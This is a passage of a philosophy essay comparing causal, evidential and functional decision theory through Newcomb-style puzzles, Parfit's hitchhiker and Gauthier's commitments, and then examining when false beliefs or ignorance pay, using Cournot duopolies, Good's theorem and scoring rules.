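| Refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Nearly all the survivors are people who pay. Yet each of them, once at the cash machine, would be $100 better off if she walked away. A traveller who follows CDT walks away, because paying has no good effects. One who follows EDT does too, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $100 poorer. If a traveller follows either theory and knows what she will do in the city, she can't sincerely tell the driver that she will pay. A traveller who follows FDT pays, because the driver's forecast depends on what her decision procedure would have her do on arrival.

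The puzzle works only if the traveller has no ordinary reason to pay. One reader of Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagined a driver who looks travellers up online and leaves behind anyone who has written that she would refuse to pay. Another replied that standard theories already allow for the value of a good reputation. CDT recommends paying if it will get the traveller a lift next year, or if she cares enough about keeping her word. So the theories differ only in the case of a selfish traveller who will never need another lift.

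### Two transparent boxes

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the player owes nobody anything. As before, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects her to leave the thousand on seeing the million. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. A player who would leave the thousand usually sees the million, and on the rare occasions when she doesn't, she takes the thousand. She averages

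0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

A player who would take everything averages $11,000, like a two-boxer in the original problem.

To get rich, then, a player nearly always has to see $1,001,000 and take only $1,000,000. Followers of FDT will do this, but followers of CDT and EDT won't.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that with a $1,000 fare the hitchhiker faces the same problem. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because we picture death in the desert case but abandoned cash in the box case, and because it seems wrong to betray a rescuer. They conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions that depend so much on presentation. But someone who thinks that promises matter could keep both intuitions, since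 only the hitchhiker has made a promise. In that case, our willingness to pay the driver gives FDT less support than it seems to.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for leaving the thousand is that people who do so get rich. They also point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the thousand if they knew early enough that they were going to face the transparent boxes. They think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as if you had, which makes the binding unnecessary. Philosophers were arguing about this inference long before anyone proposed FDT.

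### Gauthier's farmers and the toxin

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the inference in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He held that a person should choose the dispositions that maximise her expected utility, and that an act is rational if it comes from the most profitable disposition. The traveller does best if she is trustworthy, so on his view it is rational for her to pay.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, explains the reasoning with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour knows this and will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him of help in return.

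The farmer can't sincerely promise to do something that he expects to have good reason not to do. If he thinks that only the future consequences of an act count as reasons, he can't give the assurance, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is mistaken. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible. He counts among its effects both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who deliberates in Gauthier's way can give the assurance, so he gets the help and then returns it.

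Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and by eight o'clock nothing you do can affect the money. Kavka thought drinking it couldn't be rational, but Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He observes that most people would happily spend the night tied to a couch, with a time lock ready to release the toxin into their mouths, if the scholar accepted this as proof of intention. Making up your mind to drink it is an easier way to get the million.

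Gauthier's opponents can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin. But they deny that this makes drinking it rational, and say a rational person may have to make herself irrational to get the money. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim. He thinks we should prefer an account that avoids this.

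He adds that carrying out a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. The traveller meets this condition, because without the commitment she would be dead.

### The man who ignored threats

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be worth acquiring even though acting on it is irrational. Two men live on a desert island, and each can read the other's dispositions. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and tries to use them to enslave the other. The second man can stay free only by making himself ignore threats, whatever the cost. He does so, and it works. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition, they both die.

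Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, but later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the principle. The table applies each to the mistaken threat and, for comparison, to the hitchhiker.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if... | Ignore the mistaken threat? | Pay the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| you had good reason, when you acquired it, to expect it to make your life go better | Yes | Yes |
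| you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better | No | Yes |
| you have reason to think that having it now is making your life go better | No | No |

Gauthier seems to need the second version, and his 1994 limit resembles it. But Parfit changes the story so that the second man would have died some time ago without his disposition. Rescuers have just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the second version still implies that he should let himself die. Parfit sees no reason to die out of loyalty to a disposition because it was useful in the past.

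The third version lets him hand over the coconut, but it no longer supports keeping promises. By the time the traveller reaches the city, her trustworthiness has already benefited her, and its only remaining effect will be to cost her $100.

The second man might have done better to become someone who ignores threats except when doing so would be fatal. But the bomber would have seen the exception and made only fatal threats. If we allowed exceptions anyway, we would have to allow a similar one for promises, and the traveller could be someone who keeps her word except when doing so no longer benefits her.

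Parfit illustrates the point with an example based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats are useless, and the robber sees him take it. While he waits for the robber to go, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does him no good, since the robber already knows that he is insane. On Gauthier's view the act is still rational because it results from a profitable disposition, a conclusion Parfit finds very hard to believe.

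Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's theory, but it handles this example better. The robber responds to the drug, not to a forecast about the manuscripts, so supposing that the man leaves them alone doesn't make the robber any more dangerous, and FDT gives no support to burning them. On the island, however, the bomber responds to what the other man would do if threatened. If such lapses are rare enough, FDT agrees with Gauthier's original view that the other man should ignore the threat and die.

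Parfit has a general answer to the argument from commitment. The traveller's rescue requires her *disposition* to pay, but the payment itself doesn't help to save her, and Parfit would call it an unwelcome side effect. Someone might reply that she can't have the disposition without paying if the driver is good enough at reading her. Parfit says this makes no difference. If the second man can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, we may excuse him, but handing it over would still have been the rational thing to do.

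### What Rachel envies

Yudkowsky replies to Rachel that a rational person never envies anyone else's mere choices. If the predictor rewarded genes, she could reasonably envy Irene's genes. But it pays anyone who predictably leaves the thousand, so Yudkowsky thinks Rachel envies only Irene's choice, and he advises her, "Just do the act you envy."

Chappell replies that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. She wishes she had it so that the predictor would give her the million, and she would then like to surprise everyone by taking the thousand too.

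Chappell seems right about what Rachel wants. But a 99% accurate predictor gives both prizes to only one two-boxer in a hundred, so she can't count on getting it. A follower of FDT will tell her to accept the choice that comes with the disposition. Rachel can agree that the two come together and still regard the choice as a drawback of the disposition, as Parfit does.

Yudkowsky's principle also has an awkward result on the island. When the mistaken threat comes, the man who ignores threats has good reason to envy anyone who would hand over the coconut. A defender of the principle could reply that the threat-ignorer should compare their whole lives, including the slavery that the more compliant man would have suffered. But then he is no longer asking whether he envies a mere choice.

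### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks we should test decision theories much as pharmacologists test drugs, by changing one thing, holding irrelevant factors constant and comparing the results. In Newcomb's problem, which choice does better depends on what we change. If we change only the act, two-boxing does better. If we change the player's decision theory before the predictor studies her, theories that lead to one-boxing do better. The same is true when the boxes are transparent.

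Greene prefers to change the theory. Ignorance, weakness and bad luck already keep people from their goals, and he finds it odd to treat rationality as one more obstacle. So he looks for the theory whose followers do best when they have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. He excludes games that reward or punish people for the theory they follow.

This test doesn't favour everything that is correlated with success. In the smoking lesion case, changing someone's decision theory doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so theories that let her smoke do better.

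Greene finds faults in earlier theories built on the same idea. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" carries out plans she has actually made, so she takes both boxes if she first hears of the predictor when it is too late to plan. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the plan she would have chosen before she had any evidence, but an agent with no evidence can hardly know the date. If the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, the best plan for someone who reasons causally depends on whether that moment has passed. Greene thinks FDT might solve this problem.

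His test compares theories from the moment an agent could adopt them. He says that if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, we would be testing whatever produced her rather than her way of making decisions. This restriction is significant because followers of FDT one-box in that case too.

Greene's results identify the theory that would have been profitable for Rachel to hold before the predictor studied her. She can accept them, because she has already admitted that she would have been better off as a one-boxer. To show that she chose irrationally, Greene also needs the premise that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it. Parfit's objection to Gauthier's claim about dispositions also applies to this premise about theories.

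### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which a follower of FDT accepts a horrible death to avoid paying $100. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it expected her to take the right box, so the bomb is in the left. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

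Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100. Under FDT, MacAskill says, she takes the left box and burns.

To see why, suppose that the simulated agent sees the same bomb and note as the real one. Imagine a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box in this situation, and another trillion trillion who would take the right. The predictor expects nearly everyone in the first group to take the left box, so it puts no bomb there and they pay nothing. About one member of the group burns to death. Nearly everyone in the second group pays $100. Each member of the first group has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of dying, so the first group does better on average unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶.

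The calculation depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out in reply that the simulated agent might see no bomb. If so, the real agent, seeing a bomb, could take the right box without affecting the forecast, and followers of FDT would do so.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what each option will bring, she should choose the one with the best result. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. But a player who leaves the thousand when she can see the million also violates it, as does the selfish traveller who pays the driver. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has therefore already rejected the principle, and for her the bomb case differs only in that the agent loses more by violating it.

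Demski answered MacAskill on behalf of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. He judges a policy by its expected value before the agent learns which situation she is in. By that standard, taking the left box is best, because the probabilities in the story make the fatal case almost impossible for anyone with that policy. MacAskill objected that judging by earlier beliefs gives silly advice. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovered that she prefers hummus would have to order avocado. Demski replied that a policy can include a different action for each thing the agent might learn. Even by her earlier beliefs, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always order avocado". People who follow his standard can therefore learn from experience, but it differs from ordinary updating in cases like the bomb, where what the agent would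 do on seeing something affects how likely she is to see it.

### How rare must the losses be?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent may sometimes lose by following FDT. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage to anyone who won't pay her $1,000. She sends her demand only to people she expects to pay, but she wrongly expects this of 0.09% of those who would refuse. People who would pay always lose $1,000, while those who would refuse lose an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, a follower of FDT would pay.

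Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He lowers the blackmailer's price to $1 and supposes that the victim will be ruined if he refuses and will never face a similar threat again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. People who refuse to pay rarely get a blackmail letter, but he thinks this doesn't matter to a victim who already has one, since the victim can't choose never to have received it. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept.

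Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the letter, followers of CDT do better, but followers of FDT do better when we also count how seldom they receive it. A reader objected that the first comparison gives too much weight to situations that followers of FDT are unlikely to meet. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He would rather test a theory over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, though he concedes that he can't prove this is the right test.

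Followers of FDT are unlikely to face the bomb, so the case doesn't show that they usually do badly. But this doesn't help the agent who already sees the bomb, and both sides agree that she will burn if she takes the left box. They still disagree about whether she has a reason to take it because other people with her policy do well, or because she could earlier have expected to do well herself.

In Schwarz's own example, Procreation, which doesn't depend on a rare mistake, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none and he wouldn't exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he has children. Followers of CDT in his position don't, and their lives are much better. A defender of FDT could reply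 that more of its followers get to exist, but that benefit comes from the father's decision. The son's own decision only makes him miserable.

### When does a forecast depend on the agent?

MacAskill also criticises the line that FDT draws between a forecast and a mere correlation. Suppose that some physical condition causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. A follower of FDT takes both boxes. Now suppose that an intelligent being checks people for the same condition and puts the money in the boxes of those who have it. The follower of FDT may have to treat this as a forecast and take one box. There could be a series of cases in between, in which the being understands less and less of what it is doing. Somewhere in the series a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

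MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators give different answers if the sign means the same in both places, but the same answers if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. A follower of FDT needs to know whether the predictor's model and her own reasoning compute the same function, and MacAskill thinks this also depends on how we interpret them.

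These problems don't affect the claim that it can be rational to act on a profitable disposition. Someone could accept it and look for a different way to specify which forecasts matter. But until defenders of FDT can specify this, the theory is hard to apply to any predictor that doesn't simulate people outright.

### What to do, what to commit to and what to build

Much of this dispute runs together three questions. For transparent boxes, the theories give these answers:

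| Question | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should she leave the thousand when she can see the million? | No | No | Yes |
| Should she bind herself to leave it before the predictor studies her? | Yes | Yes | She has no need to |
| Should an engineer who wants her to get rich build her to leave it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theories disagree about the first question, what she should do once she sees the million. Arguments that it pays to be someone who leaves the thousand apply to the other two questions, where there is little to dispute. They apply to the first only if we add a principle like Gauthier's.

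In the bomb case, committing to take the left box is different from being designed to take it. Under CDT, an agent who learns about the predictor after its death gains nothing by binding herself to take the left box, because the predictor has already made its forecast. But an engineer who built her before the predictor ran its simulation and cared only about her average result would have wanted her to take it.

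MacAskill thinks a causal decision theorist can answer all of these questions by asking what has the best effects. She can call an act irrational and still say that it comes from the best character to have. Yudkowsky and Soares find this strange. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, yet if some other theory were correct, parents would have to hide the textbooks from her. MacAskill replies that what he would want for his daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. He adds that in practice nobody has time to apply any of these theories, and most people do better with rules of thumb.

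An engineer could also change what the agent wants. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. If an agent cared enough about the driver, it would pay him without needing a new theory of rational choice. Schwarz adds that a vengeful CDT agent rarely attracts blackmailers, because it would rather suffer than give in. The agent Schwarz would build would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks predictors like Newcomb's practically never turn up in a world like ours.

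## False beliefs and ignorance that pay in money

False beliefs can make people richer even without a predictor like Newcomb's, and Schwarz may be right that such predictors almost never exist. Someone may pay for the belief itself, as in Chappell's story about the fallacious argument. The belief may improve the believer's performance. Or other people may find out about it and treat her differently.

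Whether someone should acquire a false belief for money can depend on whether the belief causes the payment or the payment is based on a prediction of the belief. Suppose a $50 pill would give a woman a false belief, and a billionaire offers her $1,000 for having it. If he will scan her brain tomorrow and pay her if he finds the belief, she should take the pill under CDT, EDT and FDT, provided the belief does her no other harm. Suppose instead that he predicted yesterday whether she would have the belief, and has already paid her or decided not to. The pill can no longer cause the payment, so under CDT she should keep her $50. Under EDT she should take the pill if doing so is strong enough evidence that she was paid, and under FDT she should take it if the prediction depends on her decision procedure.

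| How the false belief pays | The belief causes the reward if... | Somebody merely predicts the belief if... |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pays for it | the payer checks what she believes | the payer acts on a forecast |
| It improves her performance | she does better because she has it | (this can't happen) |
| Other people respond to it | they find out what she believes | they guess in advance what she will believe |

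### Is a payment a reason to believe?

Everyone agrees that an offer of money for a belief can be a reason to act. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which a man will get a large sum if he believes that the lights are on in his office. He can get the money by turning them on, which makes the belief true and gives him excellent evidence for it.

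The harder cases are those in which the person offered the money can't make the belief true. Kelly thinks the money is still no reason to *believe*, because nobody can hold a belief on that basis. He tests what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. An agnostic decides that she would be better off religious, immerses herself in ritual and eventually believes in God. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. Her belief is now a liability, but she goes on believing, so it didn't rest on its advantages. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to convert herself, she would have stopped trying. Her plan did rest on the advantages of belief, and Kelly thinks they could make the plan rational but not the belief. He admits that he has no full account of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

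Rinard (2018), in *Equal treatment for belief*, argues instead that we should decide what to believe in the same way as we decide what to do. If we should choose the act with the highest expected value, we should also have the belief with the highest expected value, among those we are able to have. Evidence usually still counts, because true beliefs are usually useful, but it isn't automatically a reason to believe.

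Rinard objects that on a view like Kelly's, a person should take the pill but shouldn't have the belief it causes, and nobody can do both. Some philosophers avoid this by saying only that the person should *try* to believe. Rinard replies with a story about two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. An eccentric billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even. The captains have no evidence either way, but both try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds, while Captain Bellwether fails and his miners die. If the captains should have tried to believe but shouldn't have believed, then Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather made a mistake, which Rinard thinks is backwards.

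The story is awkward for anyone who says that Merriweather shouldn't have his belief. But Kelly's side can praise him for saving his team and still say that he has no grounds for his opinion about the stars. Rinard agrees that he has no grounds, but the two sides disagree about whether that settles what he should believe.

The stars example also illustrates an argument against Rinard's view. When the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, we should normally suspend judgement, but when the practical reasons for two acts are evenly balanced, we may do either. In *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, Berker (2018) uses ties like these to ask how evidential and practical reasons could combine into one verdict, and concludes that there are no practical reasons for belief.

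*Against the New Evidentialists* (Rinard 2015) answers several other arguments by saying that they set the standard for a reason so high that practical reasons for action would fail it too. Another common answer to Kelly is that we can believe for practical reasons because we can cause our beliefs for practical reasons. *On believing indirectly for practical reasons* (Schmidt 2021) argues that this strategy has limits, because the strategy assumes that reasons for being in non-intentional states can't be reduced to reasons to act.

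Rinard, who used to hold the view she now rejects, says that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other. Someone deciding whether to take the pill doesn't need to settle the dispute, since Kelly and Rinard can both tell her to take it. Kelly would say that the pill-taker had rationally given herself an irrational belief, much as the man in Parfit's story rationally drugs himself to defeat the robber, while Rinard would say that the pill-taker now believes what she should.

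### Overconfidence that improves the result

A false belief can make someone richer without anyone offering a reward for it, if it makes them work harder. *Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality*, an essay on beliefs that help make themselves true, describes a hypothetical person who becomes a millionaire if she believes she can be one. If she instead believes she can be a trillionaire, she ends up with $100 billion, which is a tenth of what she believed she could make but 100,000 times what she would have made with the first belief.

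The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose a saleswoman who expects to make *x* sales in a month makes 10 + *x*/2.

| Sales she expects | Sales she makes | Error in her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 too low |
| 20 | 20 | None |
| 30 | 25 | 5 too high |
| 40 | 30 | 10 too high |

Only a forecast of 20 is accurate. If she earns $100 per sale, expecting 30 sales earns her $500 more than expecting 20, even though she sells fewer than 30. The belief causes the extra earnings, so it is equally useful under all three decision theories.

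She will find it hard to keep expecting 30 if she knows the formula. She can work out that she would then sell 25, so she lowers her forecast to 25, works out that she would then sell 22.5, and so on down to 20. The belief may also affect her other decisions, such as how many items to order. If she orders 30, she will have five left over, and a loss of $100 on each would wipe out the gain. One reader of the essay asked more generally how a person who deliberately adopts a false belief can tell whether it is still helping, since she presumably stops thinking that it is false.

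Another reader complained that the essay mixes up useful false beliefs with self-fulfilling ones. The essay opens with a box that doesn't contain a diamond yet but will if the agent believes it does. Either belief about the box will turn out to be true, so the agent can choose the profitable one without losing accuracy. The saleswoman, however, gets the extra $500 only by being wrong.

Yudkowsky told Rachel not to envy other people's choices, since she could choose the same way. The essay also tries to apply this advice to beliefs, but concedes, "Alas, my belief cannot be whatever I like." This seems right for most beliefs most of the time. Kelly describes an athlete who expects to do badly because she has overwhelming evidence that she will. Her pessimism makes her perform worse, and Kelly remarks that her rationality seems to be part of her problem. If she can't choose to be more optimistic,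 she could reasonably envy a deluded rival.

### When rivals know about the mistake

A false belief can also pay because of how other people respond to it. Suppose two firms sell the same product. Their managers, Joan and Walter, each decide how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. The price is 12 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. Economists call this kind of market a Cournot duopoly.

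If Walter produces *w* and Joan produces *j*, Joan's firm earns *j* × (12 − *j* − *w*), which is highest when *j* = (12 − *w*)/2. The same formula holds for Walter with the letters swapped. If both managers know the facts, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose that Joan wrongly thinks the price is 15 minus the total output. Walter knows the truth and knows about her mistake. Joan knows what he thinks too, but she considers him too pessimistic. Their outputs are then

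*j* = (15 − *w*)/2 and *w* = (12 − *j*)/2

which gives *j* = 6 and *w* = 3. The price is 3, so Joan's firm earns 18 and Walter's earns 9.

If Walter doesn't know about the mistake, he produces 4 as before. Joan expects that and produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5. The price falls to 2.5, and her firm earns only 13.75.

Acting on her mistake costs Joan 2.25 in both cases. When Walter produces 3, she could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, but she produces 6 and earns 2.25 less. When he produces 4, she could earn 16 by also producing 4, and she again earns 2.25 less. She still gains overall in the first case because Walter cuts his output from 4 to 3, which is worth 4.25 to her. She would do better still if he thought she was mistaken and she wasn't, just as Rachel would do best if the predictor expected her to leave the thousand and she took it.

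One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggested that a follower of FDT in Parfit's desert would pay $50 to implant a temporary false belief that she will pay the driver $100. This would save her $50, but only if the driver responds to what she believes and can't foresee what she will do.

The size of the error also matters. Joan's output of 6 is what she would choose if she could announce her output first and let Walter respond, so no other mistake could earn her more. If she thought the price was 18 minus the total output, she would produce 8 and earn 16, the same as with a true belief. A larger error would earn her less.

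Suppose the firms' owners know the truth and can choose whom to hire. One owner's profits would be:

| | Rival's manager is accurate | Rival's manager thinks 12 is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hires an accurate manager | 16 | 9 |
| Hires a manager who thinks 12 is 15 | 18 | 10 |

Each owner earns more with a mistaken manager, whatever the other does. If both hire one, each firm earns 10 instead of the 16 it would have earned if neither had, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma.

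*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two traders with private information. An overconfident trader can expect to make more than his rational opponent, and more than he would make if he were rational. Kyle and Wang explain this by comparing overconfidence to a commitment in a Cournot duopoly. Under some conditions, two investment funds both hire overconfident managers and both do worse as a result.

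### Can a profitable mistake last?

Joan ought to notice that something is wrong, because when total output is 9, she expects a price of 15 − 9 = 6 but gets 3.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) describes a mistake that this kind of evidence does not correct. The managers in its model adjust their beliefs to fit the prices they see, which also vary at random, but some are certain of a wrong figure for how steeply the price falls as output rises. In Joan's market it falls by 1 for each extra unit. Suppose she is certain that it falls by only 0.5. The prices she sees will then lead her to believe that the average price is 7.5 minus half the total output. With that belief she produces 6 and Walter produces 3. Her formula correctly predicts an average price of 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, so she sees no need to experiment and carries on earning 18. If she did vary her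 output, the price would move twice as far as she expected.

Joan gains no such advantage from keeping an open mind. If she allows for a range of slopes that includes the true one, she can learn the truth and earn 16 like everyone else. As He and Libgober show, mistaken people in this sort of market can reliably outperform accurate ones only by ruling out something the accurate ones consider possible.

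They also find that the advantage disappears if nobody can tell who is mistaken, because everyone then faces the same mix of rivals and an accurate manager responds best to it. He and Libgober's companion paper, *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices*, studies managers who exaggerate how closely their own information about demand matches their rival's. The exaggeration helps managers who still have to learn from prices how demand responds, but it harms those who already know.

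Economists have disagreed for decades about whether markets drive out irrational people. *Overconfidence and Market Performance* recounts that some economists, at least since Armen Alchian in 1950, have argued that irrational people earn less and either learn better or lose out to more rational competitors. Others, including Kyle and Wang, argue that overconfidence can thrive. Joan's market could support either side, since her mistake earns her more than the truth would if Walter knows about it and less if he doesn't.

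### Paying not to know

Ignorance can be profitable too. Robbers have little reason to threaten a shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe, so she might sensibly refuse to learn it. Her ignorance causes the benefit, so followers of all three decision theories could refuse to learn it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a follower of EDT would pay a large sum not to look into the opaque box, even though looking has no effect on its contents.

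Suppose the player may look before she chooses, and the predictor takes this into account and is still 99% accurate about her final choice. As in Wells's version of the game, a follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, the same as for two-boxing and one-boxing in the original problem, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. For a predictor with accuracy *a*, the most she would pay is $2,000,000*a* − $1,001,000, which gives Wells's figure of $799,000 at 90%.

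In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) programmed agents to play several multi-step games, including this one. Their EDT agents avoid looking, while their CDT agent is indifferent because it will take both boxes regardless. In another of their games, though, the CDT agent pays $300,000 before the predictor makes its forecast for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The EDT agents don't need the contract. An FDT agent wouldn't pay to avoid looking or to get the contract, since it can look and still take one box.

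Paying to avoid information seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a bettor who can win or lose $1 on a racehorse and may first listen to a tip. Suppose she gives the horse a 50% chance, so that the bet is worth nothing on average. She thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse's chance is 70% after a good forecast and 30% after a bad one. If she bets only after a good forecast, she gains an average of

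0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) = $0.20

If the tip turned out to be useless, she could ignore it, so listening can't hurt her on average.

Good's proof uses the same probabilities for the horse whether or not the bettor listens. A follower of EDT can't do that in Newcomb's problem, because she is 99% confident that the box is full if she doesn't look and only 1% confident if she does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that paying is a mistake by her own standards. A causal decision theorist will still object that the fee buys her nothing, since it doesn't change what is in the box.

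Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow have a counterexample that doesn't involve a predictor. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position on either side. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the hand is at an even position, or one that pays $1 if it is at an odd position. If she doesn't look, she gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and buys neither. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she gives "even" a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so she always loses 60 cents if she looks.

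Ahmed and Salow argue that she can't just bet against her first impression, because she can't tell exactly which three positions her glance has left open. If she could, she would know that the hand was at the middle one. They accept that this account of her evidence is controversial, and claim only that Good's theorem isn't obvious if it depends on rejecting that account. A machine that read the clock exactly and placed the bet for her would make her 40 cents every time. So she would make money by letting her bet depend on where the hand is, but she can't do that by looking.

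Neal considers a different version of Newcomb's problem, in which the chance to look costs $500 and comes up by sheer luck after the predictor has made its forecast. He finds the case for not paying persuasive. After all, if she is going to take both boxes whatever she sees, she could take both for nothing. But suppose a habitual one-boxer follows EDT and thinks that the predictor couldn't have foreseen the offer. She can then pay to look without giving herself any evidence that the box is empty:

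| What she does | Value under EDT |
|---|---|
| Takes one box without looking | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes without looking | $11,000 |
| Pays $500, looks and takes both | $990,500 |

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would pay up to $1,000 for information that can't change which boxes she takes afterwards. She would also pay up to $979,000 to avoid the same information if the predictor had foreseen her looking. This is a good reason to doubt EDT, though a one-boxer could reply that the two offers give the agent different evidence about the forecast.

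Either way, a player who stays ignorant doesn't have to believe anything false. When she declines to look, she is 99% sure the box is full, which is what her evidence supports. Kelly thinks even a perfectly rational believer could choose which questions to investigate based on which beliefs would be useful to her, as long as she followed whatever evidence she found.

### Useful to whom?

Joan's belief that the price is 15 minus the total output earns her firm 18 if Walter is accurate about demand and knows what she believes, 13.75 if he is accurate but doesn't know, and 10 if he makes the same mistake. Her evidence about demand could be the same in all three cases, so how much a belief earns is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it.

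The owner knows that the right number is 12. He is rational to hire Joan, but this doesn't improve her estimate. If Joan owned the firm and took a pill to make herself believe the number was 15, the same person would have made the rational choice and ended up with the bad estimate. Rinard could say that Joan should have this belief and Kelly could say that it is irrational, but both would agree that the evidence points to 12.

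## False beliefs that pay in accuracy

Joan's mistake about demand made her firm richer but left her with a bad estimate. Someone who thinks that belief should aim at truth can say that no amount of profit makes up for this, because beliefs aren't for making a profit. They can't give that answer if the reward is itself a set of true beliefs. Suppose a woman cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs, and she can be right about ten things if she gets one obvious fact wrong. Philosophers call such an offer an epistemic bribe. Whether she gains by accepting it depends on how we measure the accuracy of a whole set of beliefs.

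### The quadratic scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns credences and truth values into a measure of accuracy or inaccuracy. A common one is the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score. It counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and squares the distance between that number and the credence. The inaccuracy of a credence *x* is therefore

(1 − *x*)² if the proposition is true

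*x*² if the proposition is false

Someone with credence 0.8 that it will rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and the total score for several credences is the sum of their scores.

Now suppose that a weather forecaster has credence 0.7 in rain and must announce a number. She can work out what score to expect from each announcement:

| She announces | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
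|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by announcing her real credence. To see that this is no accident, write *p* for her credence and *x* for her announcement. Her expected score is

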